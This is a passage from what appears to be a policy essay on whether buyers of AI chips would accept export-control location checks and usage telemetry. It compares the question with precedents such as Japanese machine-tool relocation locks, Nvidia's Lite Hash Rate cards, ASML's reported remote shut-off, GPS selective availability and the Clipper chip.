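The ordinary relocation detector doesn't report how a machine is used, so buyers' acceptance of it doesn't show that they would accept usage telemetry. They may even have tolerated the lock because it revealed nothing about their work.

The separate data connection on DMG MORI's machines, which owners in the European Union can end, is better but still weak evidence. The company doesn't appear to publish how many owners have objected to it. That figure would help predict chip buyers' reactions, because owners who object can keep the machine and lose only some services. A low figure could still mean that owners hadn't read the terms.

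Some of Nvidia's customers don't have that choice. Neoclouds outside the United States now have to run Fleet Intelligence to do business with Nvidia. The data may also be more sensitive than data from machine tools. A machine-tool builder doesn't normally compete with its customers for work, but Nvidia has its own cloud service, and a rival cloud company may not want Nvidia to know how heavily it uses its chips. AI developers who rent chips from cloud companies may also not want anyone to know when they are training a new model.

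Chipmakers might also use the data for commercial purposes. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that some customers connect cheaper gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Monitoring could help Nvidia stop this, so Nvidia has a reason to build the feature and those customers have a reason to refuse it. The paper also calls for rules on who may see such data and how they may use it, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

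Chip buyers are most likely to accept telemetry on roughly DMG MORI's European terms, where the supplier uses it for maintenance and the owner can end it. Machine-tool owners have never had to send usage data to an export-control authority to keep their machines running, so their experience can't predict how chip buyers would react to such a requirement.

### A fair exchange or a captive customer

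Some evidence suggests that buyers will tolerate a narrow feature in return for easier licences. CISTEC accepted the detector where it opened new markets, and International Computer Concepts would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped its customers get approved.

Burga wanted the United States to make such an offer. Under the January 2025 rules, companies in many countries could each import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. He proposed cutting this to 200 in the countries he suspected, while keeping the old limit for chips with approved security features such as location checks. At $25,000 a chip, a company that accepted such features could buy another $37.5 million worth of chips a year.

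But this company could already buy all 1,700 chips, so it would be accepting the feature just to keep what it had. METI did much the same to Southeast Asian dealers in 2014, and the exporters protested. Buyers will probably welcome a feature that gets them chips they couldn't have before, and resent one that only restores their old allowance. US rules have changed since Burga wrote, but this distinction applies to any such scheme.

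Burga also cites a 2016 US rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard. This precedent is encouraging, but customers have a reason to want encryption even without the rule, because it protects their data from outsiders. A location check instead gives outsiders information about the customer.

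Governments may also be slow to reward the feature. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face new controls, but they warn that officials may need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing ones. METI praised the lock in 2007 but did not open its special general bulk licence to machines with the lock until 2025, and then only in four countries.

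The sceptical view is that buyers tolerated the Japanese lock because the supplier's government was friendly, rival products were weak and few people noticed the feature. Kellerman makes a related argument about AI chips, though he doesn't mention machine tools. He thinks that tracking and disabling chips would transfer enormous power to the United States, but that this power would fade if China developed chips as good as Nvidia's.

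A buyer's government doesn't seem to need friendly relations with the supplier's government to accept a lock. China is the largest foreign market for Japanese machine tools and its relations with Japan are often poor, yet Beijing doesn't appear to have objected publicly to the lock. It may matter more whether a buyer's government expects the supplier's government to use the feature against it.

The United States has given other governments more reason to worry. It has changed its limits on chip exports several times since 2022. The Commerce Department also put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Fable without warning and lifted them after 19 days (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026, *GPS and the Limits of Control*).

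Buyers should be more likely to comply while competing chips are weak, but those who resent a feature will keep looking for alternatives. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the US decision to sell H200s to China didn't appear to change China's effort to build its own AI industry. If permission to buy good American chips didn't slow that effort, adding a location check to them is unlikely to slow it either.

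Publicity is the clearest difference between the two cases. Before Huang testified at a televised Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) told its audience that the bill included a remote kill switch, though the text only called for a study of such features. Hardly anyone outside the trade had heard of the lock in Japanese lathes when builders adopted it, and Boing Boing's 2014 article shows how quickly opinion could change once people learned of it.

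A cloud company in Malaysia that needs a licence and has little to hide from Washington is likely to accept self-monitoring chips. China is likely to resist them, and so, probably, is any government that wants its own data centres to keep running during a dispute with the United States.

### Other products with built-in limits

Wasil and colleagues call Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards the closest precedent for chips that report misuse. Nvidia introduced them in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. The firmware and driver detected Ethereum mining and slowed the card down. The limit didn't affect gaming, so gamers had little reason to refuse the cards, but by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. The gamers' case supports the hopeful view that buyers rarely mind a narrow limit that doesn't affect them. But the cards slowed mining without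 reporting it to anyone, so they are a better precedent for a shut-off feature than for telemetry.

The lithography machines that print the most advanced chips may have a remote shut-off. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* describes a May 2024 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Dutch maker ASML and its customer TSMC could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Both companies declined to comment, according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024). If the shut-off exists, TSMC has accepted a severe control from a supplier with no rival for these machines. But TSMC would probably also want the machines disabled in an invasion. An AI chip buyer who expected to be the target of a shut-off would have more reason to object.

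The US government degraded civilian GPS until May 2000 for fear that enemies would use it to guide weapons. According to Porteous and Kaplan, the government added errors to the satellites' signals, which limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, compared with about 16 metres for the military. People still bought receivers. A 1994 study forecast a market of $42 billion for 1994–2004 with the errors and $64 billion without them, so the policy may have held back about a third of sales even as the industry grew. Japan could likewise have lost some machine-tool sales despite record orders, though probably a much smaller share.

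GPS users also found a way round the errors. A receiver at a known position could measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby, and in 1995 the US aviation regulator awarded a $475 million contract for a system that did this. The encryption on the military signal held up much better. A delay-based location check is more like the encrypted signal, because it relies on a secret key that the owner can't easily get. Drawing lessons for restrictions on AI models, Porteous and Kaplan suggest that refusing service to identified bad actors would last longer than limiting everyone.

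The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, compares the act's proposed mechanisms with a less encouraging precedent, the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data, and the government would have held copies of the keys so investigators could listen in. Few private customers bought it, and the project failed within a few years. But those customers could use other encryption that gave the government no keys, while a company that wants the best AI chips has hardly any suppliers outside the United States.
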